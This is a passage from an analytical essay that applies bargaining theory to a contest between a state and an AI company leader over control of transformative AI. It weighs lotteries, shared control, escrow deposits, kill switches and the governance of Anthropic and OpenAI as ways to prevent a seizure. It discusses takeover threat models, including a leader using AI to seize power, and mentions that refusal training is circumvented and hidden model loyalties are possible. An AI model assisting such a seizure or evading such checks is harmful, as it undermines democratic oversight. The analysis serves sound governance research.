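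The shift in power can also happen inside one of the two sides. Powell considers a ruling group that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it settles. A chief executive could be in the same position. Suppose they control 90% of whatever the company gets while they are in charge, but only 10% after being ousted. A seizure has a 30% chance of success, a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, and a chief executive who won would certainly keep the job. If they made a deal with the state, the board would be 70% likely to replace them.

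A seizure is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the prize to the company as a whole, and the state would concede up to 0.44. But the chief executive would expect to receive only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the company's share from a deal, compared with 90% of its share from a successful seizure. The chief executive would therefore refuse any deal that gave the company less than about 0.64, which is more than the state would concede. The board could solve this by promising to keep the chief executive, if it could bind future boards to that promise.

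Powell's other mechanism, the cost of guarding against an attack for ever, can lead to a fight without any shift in power. Both sides' spending counts, although Eisenhower's worry was about one side's. If both sides are very patient, at least one will prefer to fight when guarding against each other uses up a larger share of the benefits than fighting would destroy. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of the benefits. If the state spent 15% on inspections and cyber defence and the company spent 6% on protecting itself from a raid, their combined 21% would be enough to make at least one of them prefer a fight. The model assumes that the winner could then stop spending on defence, but a leader who had just seized control of transformative AI would probably have many new enemies to guard against.

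Powell is unsure how often shifting power explains real conflicts. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus seems like a lot, and that a side losing power could arm in response. The same logic appears in well-known models of coups and civil wars, but the best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. For instance, parties that expect to lose the legislature but keep the governorship are more likely to give the governor a veto over individual budget items, which makes their policies harder to undo.

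Winning a few seats can transform a legislature because the rules give the majority so much power. It is less clear what could change the odds of an armed conflict so suddenly, but a change of allies might. Fearon and Laitin studied 30 civil wars chosen at random from 139 that had begun since 1945, and found that changes in foreign support were associated with the end of the fighting. A contest over AI could have similar turning points, such as when a much better model is developed or a cloud provider cuts off a company's computing power.

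### How fast is power shifting now?

How quickly a leader's odds could fall depends partly on how soon rivals catch up. Suppose they are always three months behind the leading company.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes such a lag more important. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays at three months, the leading company gets the capability advantage that a six-month lag used to give, though that advantage still lasts only three months.

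A short window also limits what the state can give the leader before the leader's advantage disappears. If δ is 0.9 over a year, one year's benefits are worth 10% of the whole prize, but three months' benefits are worth only about 2.6%. A leader who had a 30% chance now and expected nothing after three months would seize control at any cost below about 27% of the prize. With a one-year window, that threshold would be 20%.

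But the leader's chance of success might not fall immediately when others got an equally good model. The state would need time to build good defences with that model. It might have to repair old software in power stations and military networks, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness the state has missed.

The company's lead could even grow if its AI sped up its research faster than rivals could follow. The leader would then have reason to wait, and the state would have reason to act soon. The danger might be greatest if the leader expected rivals to catch up while the state expected the company to pull away, because each would then think its own position was about to get worse.

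### Can courts make the deal hold?

If a company leader breaks an agreement to accept supervision, the government can go to court. But legal action, like arrests and inspections, works only while the state is the stronger party. It helps less if the leader's chance of successfully seizing control is about to rise from 5% to 60%, because a court order needs people who can enforce it, and by then the police might depend on the company's AI for their communications and intelligence.

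A leader in decline has the opposite worry, that the state will break the deal. The courts will still be able to punish the leader next year, but the leader needs them to hold the state to its promises. Powell points out that even in a representative democracy, one Congress cannot bind the next. A new government might tax away the leader's share, rewrite the law that protected it or nationalise the company. If people learned that the leader had obtained the share by threatening a coup, a court would be unlikely to protect it, and many voters would be glad if the leader lost it.

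Governments keep many promises they could break. They pay bondholders and pensioners, and courts often rule against them in property disputes. A leader's share would probably be safer if it took a familiar form, such as company stock, and if taking it would frighten other investors.

A leader may accept a deal without being certain that the state will keep it. Suppose a seizure is worth 2 to the leader after costs, and the state offers 30% of the benefits every year. The leader can count on this year's payment, which is worth 0.3. The later payments would be worth 2.7 in total, and the leader believes the state will make them with probability h. The offer is then worth 0.3 + 2.7h, so a risk-neutral leader will accept it if h is at least about 63%. If the state hands over all of this year's benefits and promises 30% from next year on, h needs to be only about 37%.

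## Can control of transformative AI be divided?

The deals considered so far give the leader some fraction of the prize. Suppose instead that control of transformative AI could not be divided, so one side had to get all of it. With the usual figures (p = 0.3, c_L = 0.1 and c_S = 0.2), both sides would prefer any share for the leader between 0.2 and 0.5 to a fight, but the leader's share could only be 0 or 1. Whichever side got nothing would fight, because the leader could expect 0.2 from a seizure attempt and the state could expect 0.5 from resisting one.

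Peace would still be possible if fighting cost one side more than its chance of winning was worth, so war over an indivisible prize requires what Fearon describes as small costs and bad luck.

The prize also doesn't have to be perfectly divisible. If the two sides could split it into quarters, at least one split would always fall inside the range, because quarters are 0.25 apart and the range is 0.3 wide. Thirds might not be enough, because at p = 0.45 the range would run from 0.35 to 0.65, which excludes both one-third and two-thirds.

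Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible. One side can keep the disputed thing and pay the other for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The sides can also link the dispute to another one, so that each gives way where it cares less. A state could keep control of the AI and give the leader money, an office or a concession on another matter, as long as the package was worth at least 0.2 of the prize to the leader and the state lost no more than 0.5 of it by providing the package.

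Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, objects that this answer doesn't explain why some people accept such payments and others refuse them. Toft's examples of people who refused include the Algerians, the North Vietnamese and the Chechens. The founder of a leading AI company may already have more money than they can spend, so the state might have to offer something closer to power.

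The two sides could also take turns. If each year's benefits count for 10% less than the last, as in the earlier examples, the first three years of sole control are worth 27% of the whole prize. The leader could run the AI for three years and then hand it to the state permanently. Fearon's example is the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody at home would have accepted it. With transformative AI, the leader could also use the three years of control to make sure that nobody could take the AI away at the end.

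Finally, the two sides could draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoid expensive wars.

### Drawing lots for control

Powell's costless lottery, which could satisfy even two risk-seeking sides, also works when the prize is indivisible. Any fight gives the leader and the state each some probability of getting the prize, and the lottery can give them the same probabilities without the destruction. At p = 0.3, the leader again gains 0.1 and the state 0.2, because each avoids its cost of fighting.

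The lottery's odds don't have to match the odds of a fight exactly. With the usual costs of 0.1 and 0.2, two risk-neutral sides would both prefer any lottery that gave the leader between a 20% and a 50% chance to fighting. Even if they can't divide the prize, they can divide the chance of winning it as finely as they like. The argument requires them to agree on the odds of a fight. If they disagree because one of them has private information, they may also disagree about what a fair lottery would be.

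Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same as in court and the ruling is binding. If the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway, arbitration achieves little.

Whoever lost the draw would have nothing, while an attempt at seizure would still be worth 0.2 to a leader and fighting would still be worth 0.5 to a state. Each side could foresee this, so neither would expect the loser to accept the result.

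The loser would accept the result of the draw if it changed the odds of a fight enough. If the state won, the leader's chance of success would have to be at most 0.1, the cost of an attempt. If the leader won, that chance would have to be at least 0.8, so that the state's chance was no greater than its own cost of 0.2. Handing over the AI might change the odds enough by itself, because if whoever holds it is almost unbeatable, the loser has little to gain by fighting afterward. The dangerous time is between the draw and the handover, when the loser can still fight, using the AI if it is the leader or the army if it is the state.

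A sense of obligation might also help. The leader would keep the promise only if breaking it felt at least as bad as losing another 0.2 of the prize. For the state, the figure would be 0.5, which is harder to imagine. A president who told the country that a chief executive had won control of the AI in a random draw would face the same difficulty as Fearon's alternating kings.

People sometimes accept the result of a coin flip even when nobody can enforce it. In an experiment by Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015), reported in *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, participants could fight over an indivisible prize or flip a coin for it, and the loser could still fight. Participants often accepted the result. They did so more when their group had chosen to use the coin, but only if choosing it had cost them something.

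A related experiment, *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested a fair coin flip between unequal opponents. In theory the stronger side should refuse it. If the leader had only a 20% chance of success, the state could expect 0.6 from a fight but only 0.5 from a fair coin. A coin weighted to match their strengths would solve this. The fair coin still reduced conflict in the experiment, even between very unequal participants. But a student who loses a coin flip in a laboratory gives up a few dollars, and probably expects to win some other time. Mafia families, too, could hope to get the next contract, whereas the loser of a draw for transformative AI might never get another chance.

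Powell concludes that war has two rational explanations, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility belongs under the second. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) still lists indivisibility as a third cause of conflict, but notes this objection.

Powell's logic seems right. A fight gambles with the future just as a lottery does, and it does more damage, so an aversion to gambling is no reason to prefer it. Anyone who prefers a fight to a lottery with the same odds must value fighting itself, which the theory rules out.

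Indivisibility still matters because it can create a commitment problem where there would otherwise be none. If the leader holds 0.3 of a divisible prize and its chance of winning a fight stays at 30%, neither side gains by attacking, even without a court to enforce the deal. If the two sides instead hold a lottery for an indivisible prize, the loser gets nothing and so has a reason to break the agreement, even if the balance of power hasn't changed.

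### Why control might not be divisible

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on what "control" consists of. The most direct argument that it can't be shared is that one system could dominate all the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general, human-level abilities. If that AI improved itself fast enough, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. The project would then be a world government in practice, and others would have power only if it chose to share it.

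Forethought calls these abilities speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how far the leading project can get without outside help. It thinks a private company is less likely to reach this position than a government or group of governments, because the company's own government could take it over first. Control of transformative AI could therefore be indivisible even if the leading project can't seize it.

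If a small lead does grow into domination, dividing the computing power would not really divide control. Suppose that the leader has a share x of the available computing power, and that their chance of eventually controlling everything is

x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k),

a standard formula for contests, in which a higher k means that a small advantage matters more. If k = 1, a leader with 30% of the computing power has a 30% chance. If k = 10, that leader has about a 0.02% chance, while one with 60% of the computing power has a 98% chance.

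Splitting the chips would then amount to a slow lottery for control. To give the leader between a 20% and a 50% chance of winning, as in the original example, the two sides would have to set the leader's share of the chips between about 46.5% and 50%. That range is so narrow that one hidden data centre could wreck the agreement. Nobody knows what k would be for transformative AI, and it could change as the technology developed.

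Another argument is that one person might control the AI even if many people share control on paper. Somebody has to decide what the AI does when its instructions are unclear, and whether to change them. Forethought thinks the project's governing board would most obviously have this power. In a private company, though, the AI might answer to the chief executive, or the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it.

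A leader may also have relative goals, such as being the most powerful person in the world, which only one person can achieve. A leader who cared about nothing else would get no satisfaction from 49% of the resources and complete satisfaction from 51%, so the prize would be indivisible in value even if it were easy to divide physically. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that many participants in the AI race believe the winner will "rule the world". People who believe this may have little interest in coming second, even if second place would be comfortable.

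Moral convictions can have the same effect. If a leader believes nobody should ever create digital minds that suffer, giving that leader half the galaxy wouldn't stop others from creating them in the other half. But the leader might not need to control the other half if its owners would agree not to create such minds. Forethought sees moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them, as one advantage of a future with more than one centre of power. Moral trade works badly for a leader whose main conviction is that nobody else should have any power.

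### What the two sides could split

Much of the prize is easy to divide. Income, land, energy and the resources of space can be split into shares, and a leader who wants them for what they can buy has no special reason to insist on all of them. An AI model can also be shared, though not by splitting it. Toft uses the story of King Solomon, who proposed to settle a dispute over a child by cutting it in half, to show that some things can't be divided without ruining them. Half of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would also be useless, but each side could have a complete copy.

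Authority is harder to divide in exact proportions, though voting rules can help. If the leader had 30% of the votes on a governing body and the state had 70%, majority rule would give the leader no power. If the state instead had 35% and a group of allied governments had the other 35%, any two of the three could outvote the third, so all three would have equal influence. The leader would keep that influence only as long as the other two sometimes disagreed.

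Forethought recommends fixed, weighted votes for a body made up of countries. If every country had an equal vote, people in about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much influence as an American. One vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, and increasing it could become very easy if digital people counted as citizens. But Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become badly out of proportion.

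A veto protects a weaker party more than a minority of the votes does. How much protection it gives depends on what happens when the parties can't agree. If the AI keeps following its old instructions, the side that likes those instructions has most of the control. If it shuts down, the side that can best do without it has the advantage. The parties could also give different vetoes to different people. For example, one person could block new military uses and another could block changes to the AI's training.

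Terms of office divide control over time. Forethought suggests an explicitly temporary arrangement for the first AGI project, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, like the one made by members of the satellite organisation Intelsat. The parties would not have to settle the permanent government of the world in a hurry, and could ask advanced AI to help with the next version of the agreement. The risk is that one party would be much stronger by the time they renegotiated.

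The two sides could also divide control inside the AI. They could train it to accept certain orders only if both had approved them, and to refuse to help either side overthrow the other. Final authority would then rest with a joint procedure, which is perhaps the best answer to the claim that somebody must have the last word. This works only if both sides can check that the AI has no hidden loyalties, and if neither can secretly train another AI.

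### Building the AI together

Goldstein and Salib offer the most concrete proposal for sharing a lead. They argue that the United States and China would both be safer if they obtained transformative AI at the same time. Disarmament helped with nuclear weapons, but with AI it would sacrifice too much, because the systems with military uses would also cure diseases and create enormous wealth. Sharing looks easier, since one country's use of a model doesn't interfere with another's. But a country that had only promised to share could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

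They propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, to create the world's best AI developer. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The joint lab would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also divide the computing power used to run the models about equally, because the best model would be of little use to a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

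A state and a company leader could try a similar arrangement. The leader might keep managing the company while the state received a copy of every model, enough computing power to run it, and places for its engineers on the training team. Both would then have the same AIs.

By sharing a model with the state, the leader would give up bargaining strength that comes from having a model the state doesn't have. Goldstein and Salib call sharing a model "effectively free", but it is free only in the sense that the leader could still use the model. If a copy let the state reduce the leader's chance of success from 30% to 5%, an attempt would no longer be worth its cost of 0.1, and the leader could no longer defend their side of the bargain by threatening one. The two superpowers would each keep an army whatever happened to the lab, while a company leader might have no source of bargaining strength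 besides the model.

A joint lab also works only while it stays ahead. If either partner could build something better elsewhere, the original problem would return. Goldstein and Salib hope to prevent this by giving the lab the best researchers, the highest pay and the most computing power, but the partners would have to keep providing these for as long as AI was improving. And because both versions would come from the same base model, someone who corrupted the base might control both.

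Control could be divided if others caught up. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power to build competitive models. If they succeeded, a lab leader would face several well-equipped opponents, and any single system would be less likely to dominate. Countries left out of a joint project might steal models, cut corners on safety or even bomb data centres. Forethought therefore recommends giving them large benefits and believable assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

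### How people come to treat a prize as indivisible

Two sides may refuse to divide something they could divide. Political scientists have studied this mostly in disputes over land. Ron Hassner, in *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), argues that sacred sites are indivisible because of how believers experience them. In later work he concludes that religious groups can share only minor shrines, where sharing matters least. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is more optimistic, and draws on evolutionary and cognitive research into religion. Even at the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, negotiators could in principle put different parties in charge of access, prayer, security and upkeep, though many Jews and Arabs would still want to know who was sovereign.

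The way people defend their claims can make compromise harder. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, studied the dispute over Ulster and found that it did not have to become indivisible. Politicians chose arguments to win support, and some of those arguments left them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. A company leader who had told staff and investors that nobody else could be trusted with AI would find it awkward to accept a half share of control. So would a government that had promised never to let a private citizen have any say over the technology.

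Toft emphasises the fear of setting a precedent. A state with many ethnic minorities may fight for a worthless region because letting it go would encourage other minorities to leave. Between 1991 and 1994 Russia feared this with both Tatarstan and Chechnya. It went to war only with Chechnya, which demanded independence, while Tatarstan asked for more autonomy. Czechoslovakia could split peacefully because it had just two main groups, so no other main group could follow the Slovaks in leaving.

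A state that conceded a share of the prize to one lab leader might likewise expect others to demand one. Suppose that each would demand 0.2 of the prize, and that fighting the first would deter the rest and leave the state with an expected 0.5. The state would concede to two leaders, keeping 0.6, but would fight the first of three, because conceding to all of them would leave it only 0.4. The prize is perfectly divisible in this example. The state fights because it can't credibly promise to concede only once, which is a commitment problem of the kind Powell had in mind. Powell accepts that people bargain harder over some things than others, but thinks that this alone doesn't explain why they fail to find a less wasteful way than war to settle the matter.

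Hassner finds in *The Path to Intractability* that as a territorial dispute ages, people increasingly see the land as a single whole with definite boundaries and find it harder to think of anything they would accept in its place. Control of transformative AI doesn't have such definite boundaries yet. It could mean owning the weights, owning the chips, or having the right to give the system orders, so a leader and a state that care about different parts can still trade one for another.

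## What could make a power-sharing deal hold?

Even if the two sides can divide control of AI, each has to trust the other to respect the division. Researchers have proposed many ways to make such promises more reliable, mostly for countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to attack first. A company leader has a similar problem with the state, which may raid the company now if it expects the leader to be unstoppable later.

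### Power and intentions can both change

Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and a deal gives the leader 0.3. A few years later, better AI has raised the leader's chance of seizing control to 90%, and the leader would lose 0.1 by trying. An attempt is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is 0.5 more than the deal gives them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. As with the threat of prison, a penalty that looked severe when the two sides signed may be small compared with what the leader could now win.

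The leader's intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Someone who sincerely promises not to seize power may want it more once it is within reach, or may hand the company to a successor who never made the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, even a modest chance of this can lead the state to raid the company. If the state would lose 0.2 of the prize by raiding and 0.8 in a later seizure, it does better by raiding whenever it puts the chance of a seizure above 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Even a leader who is completely trustworthy today could face a raid if the state saw a 30% chance that they would change and seize power.

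### Making a broken promise expensive

One way the leader can reassure the state is to accept some loss. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the loss occurs and whether it depends on what the leader does.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does keeping the deal save money? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Giving away a fortune |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Paying for outside inspectors every year |
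| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the leader gets it back | Leaving a deposit |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the leader never pays it | Making a public promise |

Sunk and installment costs do little to solve the problem. A leader who has given away a fortune finds a seizure just as attractive as before, because the money is gone either way. The gift also reveals little about the leader's intentions, because a leader who is planning a seizure gains even more from avoiding a raid than an honest one does, and so would pay at least as much to look harmless.

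Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But they could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. The gifts may do much good, but outsiders can't infer from them how the founders would use power, because someone who cared about power and not money could make the same pledge.

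Tying hands is more promising because it makes betrayal less attractive. In the example, a leader who was certain to lose at least 0.5 of the prize by betraying the state would keep the deal however ambitious they were, so the state wouldn't need to know how ambitious they were. An ambitious leader would refuse to make such a promise only if they preferred an immediate fight to keeping it, perhaps because they feared that a rival would otherwise take control.

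A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. A company leader who broke a promise might lose customers and staff, but someone who controlled transformative AI might not need either. They would still lose the chance to be admired instead of feared, which could matter much more to some founders than to others.

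A leader who breaks a deal can lose more from forfeiting a deposit than from a damaged reputation. The leader could put property in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the leader keeps the deal. But if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then to break the deal. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in a country the owner doesn't control. A leading company could run its models on those chips remotely for as long as it liked, and the host country could confiscate or destroy them if the company tried to seize control.

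A leader who seized control might also use the AI to take back the deposit, and would then lose it only in the 10% of cases where the attempt failed. In that case, the deposit would have to be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 times the whole prize to cancel out a gain of 0.5. The third party could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attempt, so that the leader had to defeat the state and capture the deposit at the same moment.

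Escrow may work better for protecting a leader whose power is fading. In an earlier example, a seizure was worth 2 to the leader, but all of this year's benefits were worth only 1 and the leader couldn't count on later payments. The state could solve this by giving the leader all of this year's benefits and depositing assets worth slightly more than 1 with a foreign bank, which would release them over several years if the leader didn't attempt a seizure. The state couldn't take the assets back, and the leader couldn't use them to pay for a coup before they were released.

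### Making a seizure impossible

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees," which would make the promise very difficult or impossible to break. A company could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for a coup, or that refuses to help anyone carry one out.

Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Users often find ways around the restrictions that developers train into their models, and anyone with a model's weights, as a leader would have, can easily remove many of them. The leader might also have a second model in a hidden data centre, or use inventions that the approved model had made for harmless purposes. The guarantee would also have to last when the AI helped to build its successor. An AI that passed on its rules permanently might do so even if they turned out to be wrong, and a technique for making values permanent would also be useful to a tyrant.

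Unlike a foreign government, the state can station inspectors at the company, count its chips and require a record of everything the most powerful models do. Smaller measures that Patell and Guest suggest for the US government could also work in a company. The company could publish a rule that its AI must not help anyone take power unlawfully, announce any change to the rule in advance, and let very few people use versions without the rule. A determined leader might get around all of this, but would have to deceive or recruit more people.

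"Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A company leader would not normally own an arsenal, but a government could similarly limit its own by building military drones that do not work inside the country. Then neither a general nor someone with a hidden instruction in the software could use them for a coup. A drone can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. However, the limit would have to apply to most of the arsenal, and a leader whose company had written the software would be well placed to get around it.

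A deal could also use automatic degradation, in which a violation disables something valuable without anyone having to decide to punish it. For example, a switch might cut the power to a company's data centres if the leader defied a court order. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

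If the switch controlled the AI that ran hospitals or the electricity supply, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy might try to cause one. Letting somebody override the switch would reduce that risk, but a leader could then try to control whoever could override it. A leader could also train new models on chips without a switch.

### Keeping the two sides in balance

Forethought's proposals are for agreements between great powers such as the United States and China. In one of them, both sides grow at the same pace and respond to small violations before they become large ones. This requires that each side can see what the other is building, that both care enough about the future, and that neither could win through a single violation.

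Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to detect violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. A state and an AI company could similarly agree that the state would get new computing power whenever the company did, and that the company would not protect its data centres so well that the state could no longer shut them down. But the company might prepare a decisive attack in secret, and the state would have no smaller violation to respond to first.

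The two sides could also agree for a limited time and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A short agreement limits the damage from a mistake and gives each side a chance to check whether the other's intentions have changed. But both sides may race to become stronger before the next negotiation, which could destroy the agreement before it expires.

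Each side could also give an AI the power to enforce the agreement, even against its owner. Forethought compares this to the "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead, but thinks AI could respond to a small violation with a small penalty. Each side would have to be sure that the other's AI really worked this way. A company leader would be a particularly difficult partner, because their own engineers might have built the AI meant to restrain them.

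Better commitments can also make bargaining fail in new ways. In DiGiovanni's model of bargaining between AI systems, a system can make its commitments depend on what the other has committed to, which leaves some room to adjust. But it may also cut off communication for a while to show that its opponent can't gain by committing to a high demand first. If both do this, they may find out too late that their demands are incompatible.

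The two sides could build an enforcer together instead of binding themselves separately. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI and strong enough to punish either country. Under past proposals for a world police force, whoever captured the force could rule everyone else. Forethought hopes the countries could prevent this by designing the AI together and making it impossible to tamper with. Inside a country, the police and courts already enforce agreements, but they belong to the state. An enforcer that a company leader could trust might have to answer partly to other governments, which few states would accept.

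Finally, the two sides could come to depend on each other. Members of the European Union merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. A state could supply the electricity and security for an AI company's data centres while the company trained the models, so that neither could easily continue alone. This dependence would restrain the company only until the AI could do the state's part.

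### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In Forethought's 10,000-unit example, both sides gain most from a deal while their odds are close to even. Uncertainty also helps because people who don't know which terms will favour them have less to argue about, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*.

Suppose two sets of rules for governing AI are available. One will turn out to give the leader 60% of the benefits and the state 40%, and the other will do the reverse. If both sides know which is which, each will push for the rules that favour it, and they may fail to agree. If neither knows, each side expects an average of 50% of the benefits from either set, so they can agree on either.

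Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the political scientist Oran Young as observing that negotiators have more reason to explore together when they don't know the limits of what they can achieve. They may miss the best deal, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate. The argument is weaker if the leader has test results that the state hasn't seen, because the leader may already know which rules will help them.

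An early deal may also be a bad one. Forethought cites the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they made them, and limiting how much of their future resources they can commit.

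In a reply to Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes that the two sides agree only on general principles and leave the details for wiser people or systems to work out later. This would avoid fixing the terms too early, but each side would have to trust whoever made the later decisions, and the stronger side might have the most influence over who that was.

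Uncertainty makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't ensure that either side will keep it. An early agreement therefore has to give the weaker side real protection, such as inspections or a deposit, while both sides still want a deal.

### Company rules as promises

AI companies already have rules that limit what their leaders can do. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one that generally lets it choose a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

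The founders' share protects them from investors who might want the company to break an expensive promise about safety, but it also prevents those investors from stopping the founders. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes follow the public shareholders'. The founders' share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

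In an earlier example, a chief executive preferred seizing control to making a deal because the board would probably replace them after a deal. The founders' votes don't entirely remove that problem, since the trust chooses most of the board. But this also lets the trust elect directors who would dismiss a chief executive whose intentions had changed.

It is harder to say who can change these rules. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, and the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

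Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no rule in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. But the agreement governing the trust was not public, and loops presumed it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. That would make the trust a weaker check on a leader both groups supported, though a leader acting alone would still need to persuade them.

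The rules have also changed as the company has grown. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve voting control for its founders. Another of its articles, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that this would give the company's leaders extra voting power for the first time. The change may have been sensible, but a state that had relied on the old rules would have ended up dealing with different people.

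Even rules that nobody can change may not stop a secret plot. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They mainly choose directors and give advice, so they could miss a plan that the leader hid from the board. If the directors did find out and dismissed the leader, the dismissal would work only if staff, security guards and the AI obeyed it. A leader whose AI took orders from no one else could ignore both the board and the courts.

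OpenAI's structure raises similar questions. When it created a for-profit business in 2019, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI LP* that its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment and that anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025).

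Before making this change, OpenAI negotiated conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court. A promise is harder to abandon when an outside official has to approve changes than when a board can rewrite its own rules. But the official depends on the courts, so this protection is weakest against a leader who is stronger than the state.

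### Promising to share the profits

OpenAI's original limit resembled a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. For example, a clause could require a company to give away half of its annual profits above 1% of the world's economic output. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $3 trillion in annual profit would keep the first $1 trillion and give away half of the remaining $2 trillion.

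A clause committing a company to share very large profits could make its success less threatening to everyone else, and companies might accept it while such profits still seemed unlikely. But signing requires so little sacrifice that an ambitious leader would do it as readily as a generous one. The clause also shares money but not control. A company could reduce its payments by spending its profits on more chips, which would make its leader more powerful.

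The clause would also need a court to enforce it. Forethought notes that people in most common-law countries generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. A company's promise to donate part of its profits might be easier to enforce than a founder's promise to hand over future personal income, but neither promise would bind a leader whom the courts could no longer punish.

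### When the law forbids a deal

Some deals would have to include rival companies. If every leading company slowed down together, none of them would fall behind, and the state would have more time to prepare its defences. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will slow down on its own only to let outside evaluators work inside it, and that any other slowdown would have to include the rest of the industry.

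Competition law can make such a deal difficult, because it prohibits many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

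There is good reason for such laws, because companies that agreed to slow down could also use the agreement to raise prices or keep out new competitors. A group of leaders who coordinated closely might also be more dangerous to the state than any one of them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government could also join the agreement, which would let it check that the companies were cooperating on safety and not colluding against their customers.

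### How much assurance is enough?

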